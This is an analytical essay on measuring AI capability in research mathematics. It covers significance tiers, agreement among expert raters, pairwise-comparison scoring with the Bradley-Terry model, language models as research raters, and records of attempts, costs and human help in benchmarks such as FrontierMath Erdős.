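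A result from Aletheia is harder to classify. The agent calculated a family of constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights, without human help. Feng and colleagues rated the result Level 2. It answered questions that three mathematicians had left open in recent work, so they don't meet Epoch AI's ten-year requirement for "moderately interesting". Yet a strong researcher might be happy to work on such questions, which would make the calculation a "solid result", one tier higher. This contradiction arises because the lowest tier depends on a problem's history, while the others depend on researchers' interest in it. A better system would use the same kind of criterion for every tier and record a problem's age separately.

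How long a problem has been open is also a poor guide to its significance. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems from the Erdős collection that were listed as open. Mathematicians judged that 13 of its answers correctly solved the problem Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, including one that two mathematicians had settled in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without noticing. The other four answers were new, but Feng and colleagues rated three of them at Level 0 and one at Level 1. They concluded that many Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

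### How Epoch AI selects problems

Even good tiers are misleading if the rated problems are unusual. Mathematicians propose problems for Epoch AI's collection, and three editors, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, review them. Each problem must have resisted serious attempts, and a computer program must be able to check a proposed solution. The collection grew from 14 problems in January 2026 to 50 by the end of July.

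Automatic checking saves experts from reading every AI-written proof, but it favours problems that ask for a specific object or algorithm. For example, a program can check whether a polynomial has the right symmetries, but it usually can't check a claim that no such polynomial exists. The collection therefore leans towards combinatorics and number theory. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Romik notes that disproving the Riemann hypothesis would be the right type of problem for the collection, but proving it would not. The most famous AI result of 2026 falls outside the collection for the same reason.

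Epoch AI also estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution, so even a perfect system might solve only 60% of the collection. Epoch AI retires each problem once somebody solves it and doesn't publish percentage scores for AI systems. The launch post instead recommends statements such as "AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but no major advances". A forecaster can follow such statements over time if the ratings behind them are reliable.

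### How far experts agree

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how well experts agree by having two committees judge the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the organisers selected 170 of the 1,678 submissions and divided the reviewers at random into two groups. The 2021 experiment used 10% of that year's submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the 2021 committees made different acceptance decisions on 23% of the papers. They also estimate that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its review, which is consistent with the 2014 results.

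Both figures can be true because the committees agreed on most of the rejections. Suppose each committee accepted 23% of the papers, and half of its choices matched the other's. Each would then have accepted 11.5% that the other rejected, for a total disagreement of 23%. Two committees that each accepted 23% of the papers at random would have disagreed on about 35% of them, so the real committees did only a little better than chance.

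Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. A simple model shows that one panel's opinion is also least reliable for the upper tiers of a significance scale, which contain the results that attract the most attention. Suppose both committees' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.56. The committees would agree on half of their top 23%, as in the example above, but on only about 28% of their top 5% and 16% of their top 1%.

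Averaging more opinions makes the ratings more reliable. In the same model, the average score from three committees would have a correlation of (3 × 0.56)/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or 0.79, with the average from three other committees. Using three committees instead of one takes three times as much expert time.

These numbers may not apply to mathematics, because NeurIPS reviewers judge whole papers in another field, and mathematicians probably agree more about famous problems. But mathematicians still disagree about some problems. Bloom expects every mathematician to wonder why some of Epoch AI's problems are in the collection. Litt does not care for some of them, but defers to the specialists who do.

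### Grading proofs in First Proof

Experts seem to agree more about whether a proof is right than about how much it matters. First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten such problems to each of four systems and received 39 solutions, because a technical fault prevented one system from answering one problem. Thirty referees graded the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them.

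The grades resembled a journal's decisions: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. Some referees were unsure how to distinguish minor from major revisions, so the editors told them to treat an error as minor if they were confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. The editors also told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however badly it was written. Missing citations could therefore lower a correct proof from "essentially flawless" to "minor revisions", as happened to two solutions of the first problem, but no further.

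Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning "flawless" or "minor revisions". Two more received at least one grade of "major revisions", and no system made substantial progress on the tenth, a problem in metric geometry. The seven passes combine results from all four systems, so they don't show that any one system could solve seven problems.

The referees often agreed. On the first problem, they agreed on the grades for three of the four solutions and split between "flawless" and "minor revisions" on the other. Feng and colleagues report that in the first round of First Proof, experts were unanimous about five of the six solutions Aletheia submitted and judged the sixth correct by five votes to two.

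First Proof measures significance only indirectly. Its problems come from real research, but many are small steps in longer papers. The researchers who wrote one problem described their main observation as closer to a nice note than a fundamental breakthrough. A pass rate of seven in ten shows that AI can solve many problems of this kind, but not where those problems belong on either set of tiers.

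### When ratings change after AI succeeds

Ratings can also change over time. One of the first problems in Epoch AI's collection, given the lowest rating of "moderately interesting", asked for large hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) without a certain property. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed it. In *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian called it "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". But on July 31, 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection because, "in hindsight", it had not met the minimum standard.

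The original rating may have been too high. The problem was in the lowest tier, so a small correction was enough to disqualify it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time, and Brian had already wondered whether the AI's approach might work. Contributors also tend to choose problems they like. Epoch AI's January launch post described ratings by contributors, but by July it had an editorial board to review them. The standard may also have risen, since the removal came on the same day as the expansion to 50 problems.

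The other possibility is that mathematicians think less of a problem once AI has solved it. In March, Epoch AI had removed another problem with an AI-generated solution because a solution would not be publishable in its own right. The three other problems it removed had technical faults, such as unreliable checking programs. So both problems removed for lack of significance had AI solutions. But a solution gives people a reason to look at a problem again, and unsolved problems may not get the same scrutiny, so two cases could easily fit this pattern without any prejudice against AI.

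An inflated first rating seems the more likely explanation, especially since Brian still admired the problem after AI had solved it. Researchers could get better evidence by showing mathematicians recently solved problems, telling half of the mathematicians that a person had found each solution and the other half that an AI had, and comparing the ratings. The problems would need to be obscure, because specialists would already know who had solved the famous ones.

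Revised ratings can distort a trend when only some years have been reviewed. Suppose AI solves ten moderately interesting problems in one year and twenty in the next. If raters later remove half of the first year's problems but have not yet reviewed the second year's, the count will rise from five to twenty, and progress will appear to have quadrupled when it only doubled.

The remedy is to settle the ratings before any AI system attempts the problems. Epoch AI called its collection "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of the problems. It also listed in advance what would make a solution less impressive, such as a person supplying the main idea, an overlooked earlier result, or a search that relied on enormous computing power. The list did not include a mistaken rating, so the hypergraph problem was removed for a reason Epoch AI had not announced.

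First Proof shows how useful it is for experts to say before a test what would impress them, because nobody can then accuse them of raising the standard after seeing the answers. Richard Schwartz contributed a problem related to his own published theorem about Möbius bands, and wrote beforehand that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed". Three systems solved the problem, but all of them adapted his published proof.

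Fixing ratings preserves mistakes as well as good judgements, so a forecaster should record any later rating beside the original, with its date and the reason for the change, but base the trend on the original. This works only for problems listed in advance. For an unexpected theorem, the closest substitute is to show raters the statement without telling them who proved it.

### When the top tier stops separating systems

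AI results reached the top of Google DeepMind's levels within a year. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous AI result close to Level 3. By September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It took thousands of AI agents 88 hours, according to a Korean news report, *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협* (홍, 2026). In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both results seem to belong at Level 4 with the Poincaré conjecture, another Millennium problem. If we rate systems by their best result, including results with human help, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems now tie at the top of the scale.

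A fifth level, which might cover results that create a whole new field of mathematics, would be hard to apply. Raters would have few human examples to compare with, and decades might pass before anyone could recognise such a result. Even "once in a generation" is a loose standard, since the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture appeared only about eight years apart.

Another solution is to keep the tiers and tighten the conditions. A system that proves a Level 4 theorem alone, or on a small budget, has done more than one that needed an expert or thousands of agents. This leaves systems plenty of room to improve, but it requires a supply of unsolved problems. Once a solution is online, other systems can look it up, so the problem is no longer a fair test. At most four Millennium problems remain for testing future systems.

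Forecasters could instead count how many results a system produces in each tier. A count has no upper limit, and the middle tiers contain enough results to show a trend. But counts grow with spending, and the tiers don't show how many Level 2 papers are worth one Level 3 paper. Asking experts to compare results directly may provide that ratio.

Counting also takes a lot of expert time. First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 solutions, and most of the grading happened at a two-day meeting. At that rate, OpenAI's 377 results from October would need about 290 referees. The actual number would be lower, because rating a theorem takes less time than checking its proof, and a Lean proof needs no referee for correctness. A forecaster could also rate only a random sample. If a tier contains 20% of the results, a sample of 60 would estimate that share with a standard error of about five percentage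 points.

A scale could also include work other than proving theorems. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving conjectures, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find them. Such a test would have no correct answer to check against, so it would depend even more on experts' taste.

Counting results in the middle tiers is probably the most useful of these options for forecasting. Those tiers still distinguish between systems, and experts are more likely to agree about them than about the very best results. Famous theorems can serve as milestones, but they are too rare to show a trend.

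### Whether a solved problem still shows understanding

Some mathematicians object to using famous problems as a measure at all. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026 (Tao, 2026). It argues that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

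The medallists argue that people could once treat the solution of a famous problem as a sign of better understanding. A solution almost always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists say AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without isolating the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work. If AI can solve a problem without producing ideas that people can use, the solution no longer shows better understanding in the same way.

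One objection to the validity of significance ratings is that raters who called a problem a breakthrough were probably imagining the kind of solution a person would find. A 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be nothing like that. For such a proof, the rating can still measure capability, but it is much weaker evidence of how far mathematicians' understanding has advanced.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but does not fully accept that understanding is its main goal. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, argues that mathematicians lie along a spectrum, from those who want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems to those who want to solve problems mainly because it leads to understanding. If Gowers is right, a panel's ratings will depend on where its members fall on this spectrum, so the organisers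 should include mathematicians from both ends.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) presents two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have not fully absorbed. He also argues that if celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is itself a discovery. This would be a discovery about the problems' difficulty. A theorem that is easy for a machine to prove can still have important consequences, so raters should not rate it as less significant because it was easy.

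M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but criticises the institutions of mathematics. He argues that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for publishing more papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing results. The same problem affects any tier that depends on publication, including Google DeepMind's Levels 2 and 3.

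A practical response is to rate understanding separately, a year or two after the result appears. Raters could ask whether specialists can explain the main idea without the AI's help, and whether anyone has used it elsewhere. These ratings would come too late to measure the newest systems, but they would show whether solving problems is becoming less closely tied to understanding them.

### Rating new methods separately

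A single rating can't distinguish a proof that settles a minor question with a new idea from one that settles a major question with familiar tools. Google DeepMind's levels mix novelty and importance, because the bottom levels refer to the first and the top ones to the second.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model found a solution to Erdős problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, said the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes, a type of random process, and that this connection would be valuable well beyond the problem itself. A rating made in advance could not have included that value, because it covered only the question.

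First Proof includes solutions of both high and low novelty. One system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. The three successful solutions to Schwartz's problem closely followed his earlier argument. All four passed, so the grades alone don't show which one contained a new idea.

Novelty also matters for forecasting. In Epoch AI's commentary, Bloom observes that AI's progress had so far come from existing techniques, often combined in creative ways. Bloom compares existing knowledge to a shape with many gaps inside it, which AI has proved good at filling. The larger question is whether AI can extend the shape's boundary. A system that only combines known methods might run out of suitable problems, while one that invents methods could keep going. A count of solved problems would not distinguish the two until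 the first began to slow down.

A simple novelty rating could have three grades: a standard method in its usual field, a known method applied in a new field, and a method that specialists have not seen before. But specialists may not know where a method came from. In First Proof, some AI solutions to Schwartz's problem copied his terminology and the labels in his argument without citing him. The referees recognised the source, but they might have missed a more obscure one. Feng and colleagues call their assessment of the Erdős solutions an upper bound on novelty, because somebody may still find an earlier proof. A novelty rating should therefore go down when an earlier source turns up, even if the significance rating does not change.

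## Turning comparisons into numbers

Experts who disagree about where one significance tier ends and the next begins can instead judge which of two results matters more. A pairwise comparison model then turns their answers into scores. Because nobody has to define a top tier, a new result can always score higher than every earlier one.

### Whether comparing is easier than grading

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. One reason is that a grade depends on the grader's standard. A generous referee may call a theorem a major advance and a strict one may call it solid, though both would rank it above another theorem.

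Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the idea with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. They gave each task to 100 people, who either answered with numbers or chose the larger of two items. They then converted the numerical answers into choices so that they could compare the two groups. The people who chose between items made fewer errors and finished faster in every task. When judging distances between cities, they were wrong 17% of the time, while those who gave numbers were wrong 46% of the time.

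Comparing had a smaller advantage over scoring in the two tasks that had no right answer, which are closer to judging significance. People who compared advertising taglines disagreed 29% of the time, against 31% for those who scored them. For the relevance of search results, the rates were 22% for comparing and 27% for scoring. A single comparison also gives less information than a score out of 100, so Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial of both methods before choosing one.

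Research on exam marking suggests that the benefit of comparing work in pairs comes mainly from collecting many judgements. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 school essays that one group of examiners had compared in pairs and another group had marked in the usual way. They replaced each real comparison with an artificial one, won by the essay that a given examiner had marked higher. Scores from the artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' results in other English tests about as well as scores from the real ones. The benefit therefore came from having about 13 judgements of each essay and a statistical model that removed differences between strict and lenient examiners, rather than from placing two essays side by side.

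Comparisons may also take longer than grading. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), three quick grades per essay gave scores that correlated at 0.71 with pupils' marks on a similar essay. Comparisons needed ten judgements per essay to do as well. For 1,000 essays, the comparisons would take 304 hours and the quick grades 157. Walland and Benton used different essays for each method, so the comparison between methods is approximate.

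The main advantage of comparisons for a capability scale is that experts can make them without first agreeing on what each grade means. Comparing research may also take less work than comparing essays, because mathematicians who already know two theorems don't have to read them again. The evidence doesn't support choosing comparisons simply because people are better at comparing.

### The Bradley-Terry model

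The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the scores of results A and B. The formula is the item response formula with a second result in place of the test question, and it depends only on the difference between the scores. If 75% of experts prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1, so exp(a − b) = 3 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1.

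With three results, the comparisons may not fit together exactly. Suppose 20 experts compare every pair of A, B and C. Fifteen prefer A to B, and 15 prefer B to C. Each of these comparisons alone gives a gap of 1.1, so A should be 2.2 above C. At that gap, 18 experts should prefer A to C, but only 16 do.

The usual solution is to choose the scores that make the experts' actual choices most probable. In this model, those are the scores for which each result's predicted number of wins equals its real number. A has 31 wins out of 40, B has 20 and C has 9. B won exactly half of its comparisons and the pattern is symmetrical, so B must be midway between the other two. If r is exp(gap) for neighbouring results, A's wins give the equation

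20r/(1 + r) + 20r²/(1 + r²) = 31

Trial and error gives r = 2.36, and the gap is ln 2.36, or 0.86. If we set C to 0, B scores 0.86 and A scores 1.72.

| Comparison | Experts who preferred the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| B or C | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| A or C | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Thurstone's model is similar but assumes that judges' errors follow a bell curve. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time, the model places A above B by 0.67 standard deviations of the error. The two models usually lead to similar conclusions unless one result wins nearly every time.

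Both models can give a finite estimate of the gap between two results only if some experts disagree. If all 20 experts preferred A to B, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, so organisers should mostly pair results of similar importance. They also need plenty of judges, because with 20 experts and a 75% preference, the standard error of the gap is about 0.5, nearly half the gap.

### What a gap means

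A gap measures how consistently judges prefer one result to another, not how many times more it is worth. Suppose one theorem holds for all whole numbers and another holds for all but ten of them. If 99% of mathematicians call the first more important, the gap is ln 99, or 4.6, even though the theorems are worth almost the same. Suppose instead that experts split 60 to 40 between a theorem in logic and one in geometry because they value the fields differently. The gap is only 0.4, but many judges may think their choice is worth ten times the other.

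More consistent judges also produce larger gaps between scores. In their version of the model, Shah and colleagues divide the gap by a noise parameter, which is larger when judges are less consistent. Halving the noise turns a 75% preference into a 90% preference, and the fitted gap doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. If a forecaster used a mixed panel one year and a panel of like-minded specialists the next, AI progress could seem to double in speed when only the judges had changed. Bradley-Terry scores are therefore an interval scale at best, and only while the judges' consistency stays the same.

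Comparing bundles of results would come closer to showing how much more one result is worth. Experts could choose between one major advance and five typical papers, then between the same advance and ten typical papers, and so on. If they split evenly at ten, the advance is worth about ten papers to them. An even split means equal value no matter how noisy the judgments are. But experts may find it hard to imagine the combined value of ten papers.

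### Cycles and weak links between fields

Even if every judge is consistent, a set of comparisons can contain a cycle, in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose one expert ranks three results ABC from best to worst, another ranks them BCA, and a third ranks them CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three results the same score, as it would if the experts had chosen at random. An analyst can detect the problem by comparing the experts' actual preferences for each pair with the model's predictions, and can then fit separate scores for experts from different fields.

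Large projects can't compare every pair, since 1,000 results form almost 500,000 pairs. With only some pairs compared, counting wins can underrate results that were matched against strong ones, whereas the Bradley-Terry model accounts for the strength of each opponent. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which the two methods performed almost identically when all comparisons were available, but Bradley-Terry did slightly better when only some were.

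Results can share a scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them, as with AI models tested on different benchmarks. A few comparisons between physics and biology would link the two fields in principle, but with a large error. With 20 evenly split comparisons, the standard error of the link is about 0.45. This error moves all the biology scores up or down together, so even thousands of extra comparisons within biology wouldn't reduce it. Organisers should therefore spend much of their budget on pairs from different fields, and recruit people who know both, such as biophysicists.

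They should also be careful with software that chooses each new pair based on the scores so far. In Benton and Gallacher's data, this method had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, but its scores predicted pupils' other results less well. Choosing pairs this way inflates the reported reliability, so even when it is high, the scores still need to be checked against outside evidence.

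### Linking one year to the next

If one panel compares only results from 2026 and another compares only results from 2027, their scores have no common zero, so AI could improve enormously without changing the average score. To measure progress, both panels must also judge the same fixed set of reference items, such as human theorems of varied importance.

Suppose two reference theorems are 1.1 points apart in the first year and 2.2 points apart in the second. If the gaps between other reference pairs also double, the second panel is probably more consistent, and an analyst should halve all of its gaps. The analyst can then shift the second year's scores until the reference theorems match their old values. After these adjustments, scoring one point above a reference theorem means the same for a new AI result in either year.

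Errors in the reference items affect everything linked to them. Exam boards use comparisons to align the standards of different exams, and *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* (2022) considers an extreme case in which a harsh examiner has marked every sampled script from one exam ten marks too low. The estimated relationship between the exams would include the same error. A scale of research results needs many reference items, so that an analyst can drop any that rises or falls relative to the rest. But if mathematicians come to value all of them more, new results will appear to get worse, and an analyst won't be able to tell why from the comparisons.

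### Comparing Nobel prizes by decade

The best-known survey of this kind appeared in *The Atlantic* in 2018. Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, wanted to know whether scientific discoveries were becoming less important, so they asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. A physicist might have to choose between the Compton effect (1927 prize) and giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize). According to a passage quoted in The Wolf Report, 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each.

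In *Science is getting harder*, Collison and Nielsen scored decades rather than individual discoveries, so they did not need a Bradley-Terry model. A decade's score was the probability that scientists would prefer a random discovery from that decade to one from another decade. Physicists gave the highest scores to the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics emerged, and broadly lower ones to later decades. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century scored higher than the first, with no clear trend within it.

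The Wolf Report criticises the survey's loosely defined terms and doubts that leading physicists would have spent time on it. The vague wording is a weakness, because one physicist may have judged how surprising a discovery was and another how useful it became. Older discoveries have also had longer to enter textbooks and find applications. But the same was true in chemistry and medicine, where the later decades did better, so this can't fully explain the decline in physics.

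The choice of discoveries is a further problem. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes Collison and Nielsen as saying that they stopped at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won prizes. Nobel committees now wait longer. Before the 1970s about 90% of awards went to papers from the previous 20 years, but by 2015 the share was close to 50%, so the list for the 1980s may have been incomplete. The survey also compared only prizewinners, so it can't show whether a decade produced more good research below that level. Collison and Nielsen call it "surprisingly difficult to measure scientific progress in meaningful ways" (quoted in UnHerd).

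A similar survey could place AI and human results on the same scale, with each expert making about 15 judgements. The organisers should define importance more precisely and compare AI results with recent human work, since comparing a theorem from last month with the discovery of the neutron would be unfair.

### ProofAtlas

Language models can make far more comparisons than people can. The October 6 edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs. The models judge the importance of solving each problem, including its reach across fields, its fame and its practical impact. The top 500 come from a pool of 1,273 problems, which form about 810,000 possible pairs.

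A statistical model combines the judgements and gives each family of language models a weight. The weights are 1.00 for OpenAI's models and Claude, 0.95 for GLM and 0.90 for DeepSeek. ProofAtlas describes them as modelling choices, not measured probabilities that a judgement is correct.

ProofAtlas estimated the uncertainty in the ranks with 1,000 bootstrap fits, each refitting the scores to a random resample of the comparisons, much as METR does for its time horizons. A problem's rank that changes a lot from one fit to the next depends heavily on which comparisons happened to be in the data. ProofAtlas resampled the comparisons in groups, presumably to keep related judgements together.

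These ranges cover inconsistency and gaps in the comparisons but not errors that the language models share. If every model overrates famous problems, all 1,000 fits will too, and the range may be narrow around the wrong rank. The ranges also don't show how the ranks would change with a different definition of importance or pool of problems, or whether mathematicians would agree with them. ProofAtlas says that its ranking is "not an expert consensus".

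If a forecaster used the ranking to measure AI capability, the measure would be circular. A company could announce that its system had solved one of the 50 most important problems in mathematics when its own models had helped rank the problem that highly. The ranking models may also share blind spots with the systems that attempt the problems, because both learned from much the same text.

ProofAtlas keeps the original ranks of problems after somebody solves them, so a later change of opinion can't alter the record. An analyst could reduce the circularity by refitting the ranking without the models of the company under test, but that wouldn't remove a bias common to all language models. To remove that bias, mathematicians would have to compare a random sample of the same pairs.

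### How well language models rate research

Most tests of language models as raters have used the criteria of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. In the REF, experts score each piece of work from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, has led much of the work on language models. The REF deleted its scores for individual articles, so he and his colleagues often compare a model's score for an article with the average score of the department that submitted it. This makes the correlations weaker than they would be with the articles' own scores.

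Even so, *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) found that ChatGPT's scores correlated more strongly with the REF results than citations did in 28 of 34 fields. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025), Thelwall and Mohammadi tested a range of models on 2,780 health and life science articles and again found moderate correlations. Averaging five scores per article improved the results in all 16 of their tests. But the scores bunched together, and no model gave any article the lowest grade. Thelwall and Mohammadi therefore treat individual scores as unreliable and use them only to rank articles.

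The models do not seem to be evaluating the research itself. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' scores for 58 articles with a department's private ratings. The correlations were moderate whether the models read the full text or only the title and abstract, and Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models guess the score.

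A language model's scores also depend on its instructions. In *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025) asked ChatGPT to score 1,566 articles for their value to Mauritius. These scores had almost no correlation with ChatGPT's ordinary quality scores or with citations. Anyone who publishes a scale based on language models should therefore include the exact instructions, because a different definition of value can produce an unrelated ranking.

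More recent work makes the models look weaker next to human reviewers. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on all 11,513 scored submissions to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Its best correlation with the reviewers' average score was 0.20, while a single human reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.45 with the average of the other reviewers. In a sample of 126 papers, human scores also predicted citations better, with a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.38 for the best method that used a language model.

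Huang and Zhou found no advantage in asking the model for comparisons instead of direct scores. On a smaller set of 232 papers, direct scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42, and ratings from pairwise comparisons at 0.41. When they gave both methods the same number of queries and averaged the direct scores, the correlation for direct scoring rose to 0.48, while the pairwise correlation stayed at 0.41. This agrees with Benton and Gallacher's finding that the number of judgements matters more than their form. But Huang and Zhou updated the pairwise ratings one comparison at a time, as in chess, and they note that a Bradley-Terry fit to all the comparisons would have been a stronger method.

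Language models also make errors that people are less likely to make. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which compares research proposals in pairs, tested whether AI judges kept their verdicts when the two proposals were shown in reverse order. Ten of the 11 judges kept them 71% to 93% of the time, but GPT-4o kept them only 45% of the time. Asking every question in both orders exposes this problem. The effect of polished writing is harder to correct for. Huang and Zhou cite a study of 60 papers in which automated rewriting, mostly of style, raised AI reviewers' scores without any new experiments.

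The REF and ICLR studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may be better judges. But Thelwall and Mohammadi found no clear benefit from reasoning, so models that get better at solving problems may not get equally better at rating them. For now, a forecaster could use language models to roughly rank a large batch of results, such as the 377 that OpenAI released in October. Experts could then compare a random sample from the whole batch, including results that the models ranked low, to check how far the ranking can be trusted.

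## Recording attempts, costs and human help

Proving the same theorem can be strong or weak evidence of an AI system's capability, depending on how the system did it. Succeeding at the first attempt for $50 is stronger evidence than succeeding at the hundredth attempt after a mathematician suggests the main idea. A forecaster therefore needs a record of the attempts, cost and human help behind a result before placing it on a capability scale.

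### What the record should contain

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) restates the claim that AI can do research mathematics as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and people who seem to disagree about AI may only have filled in the blanks differently.

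Most public evidence is incomplete. Tao complains that companies announce successes but not failures. They often omit the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing cost and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems. An announcement therefore doesn't show whether a rival model or last year's model could have done the same.

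The table lists what a record needs. The example is a problem that GPT-6 Astra solved in Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark.

| What to record | Example: Erdős problem 74 |
|---|---|
| Every problem attempted (the denominator) | 68 problems, chosen before the test |
| The exact question, and how much of it the result answers | A statement in Lean, which the model disproved in full |
| Number of tries, including failures | One scored attempt, and six in total, all successful |
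| Money and time | $218 and 15 hours for the scored attempt |
| Human input | People chose the problem and the Lean statement, then gave no further help |
| Earlier literature, and who searched it | No known solution in August 2026, according to the curator of the Erdős problems website |
| How somebody checked the answer | A program that replays the proof in Lean |

### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that collects Erdős's problems. In August 2026 it listed 652 as open, and he chose 68 of them for the benchmark. He required that each problem's solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Bloom had earlier criticised using the whole collection to measure AI progress, because some problems are famous and others were forgotten until his website revived them.

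Bloom's selection is still a matter of taste. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. He doubts that one idea would solve all seven, but related problems tend to be solved or remain unsolved together, so the benchmark provides somewhat less information than 68 unrelated problems would.

An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access or human guidance, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

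At the launch on September 1, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, about how many colours certain infinite graphs can need, and proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247.

These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model has to translate its argument into Lean within the same budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside the benchmark. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite.

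Astra solved only two problems, so the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. A model that solves none of 68 problems could still have a true rate of 4%, so the scores alone barely separate the five models. Repeated attempts separate them better. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra again on the same problems, sometimes with a larger budget or a different set-up. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models each failed on both problems, so luck is unlikely to explain Astra's lead.

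Astra also solved three more problems with the extra attempts. It disproved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and proved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. It failed on another 56 problems in 172 attempts. Repeated attempts helped Astra reach the total of five solved problems, because a system with a one-in-three chance per attempt will succeed at least once in three attempts about 70% of the time. The success rates for the five problems add up to 3.2, which is a better estimate of how many problems Astra would solve in a single pass with this mix of budgets.

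The cost of a solution depends on which failed attempts are counted. Astra's cheapest disproof of problem 74 cost $47. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 for two solutions, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000 for five solutions, or more than $44,000 each. A company that reported only its cheapest success would make the cost per solution look almost a thousand times lower than this overall average. A record should therefore include both the cost of the successful attempt and the total spent on all the problems.

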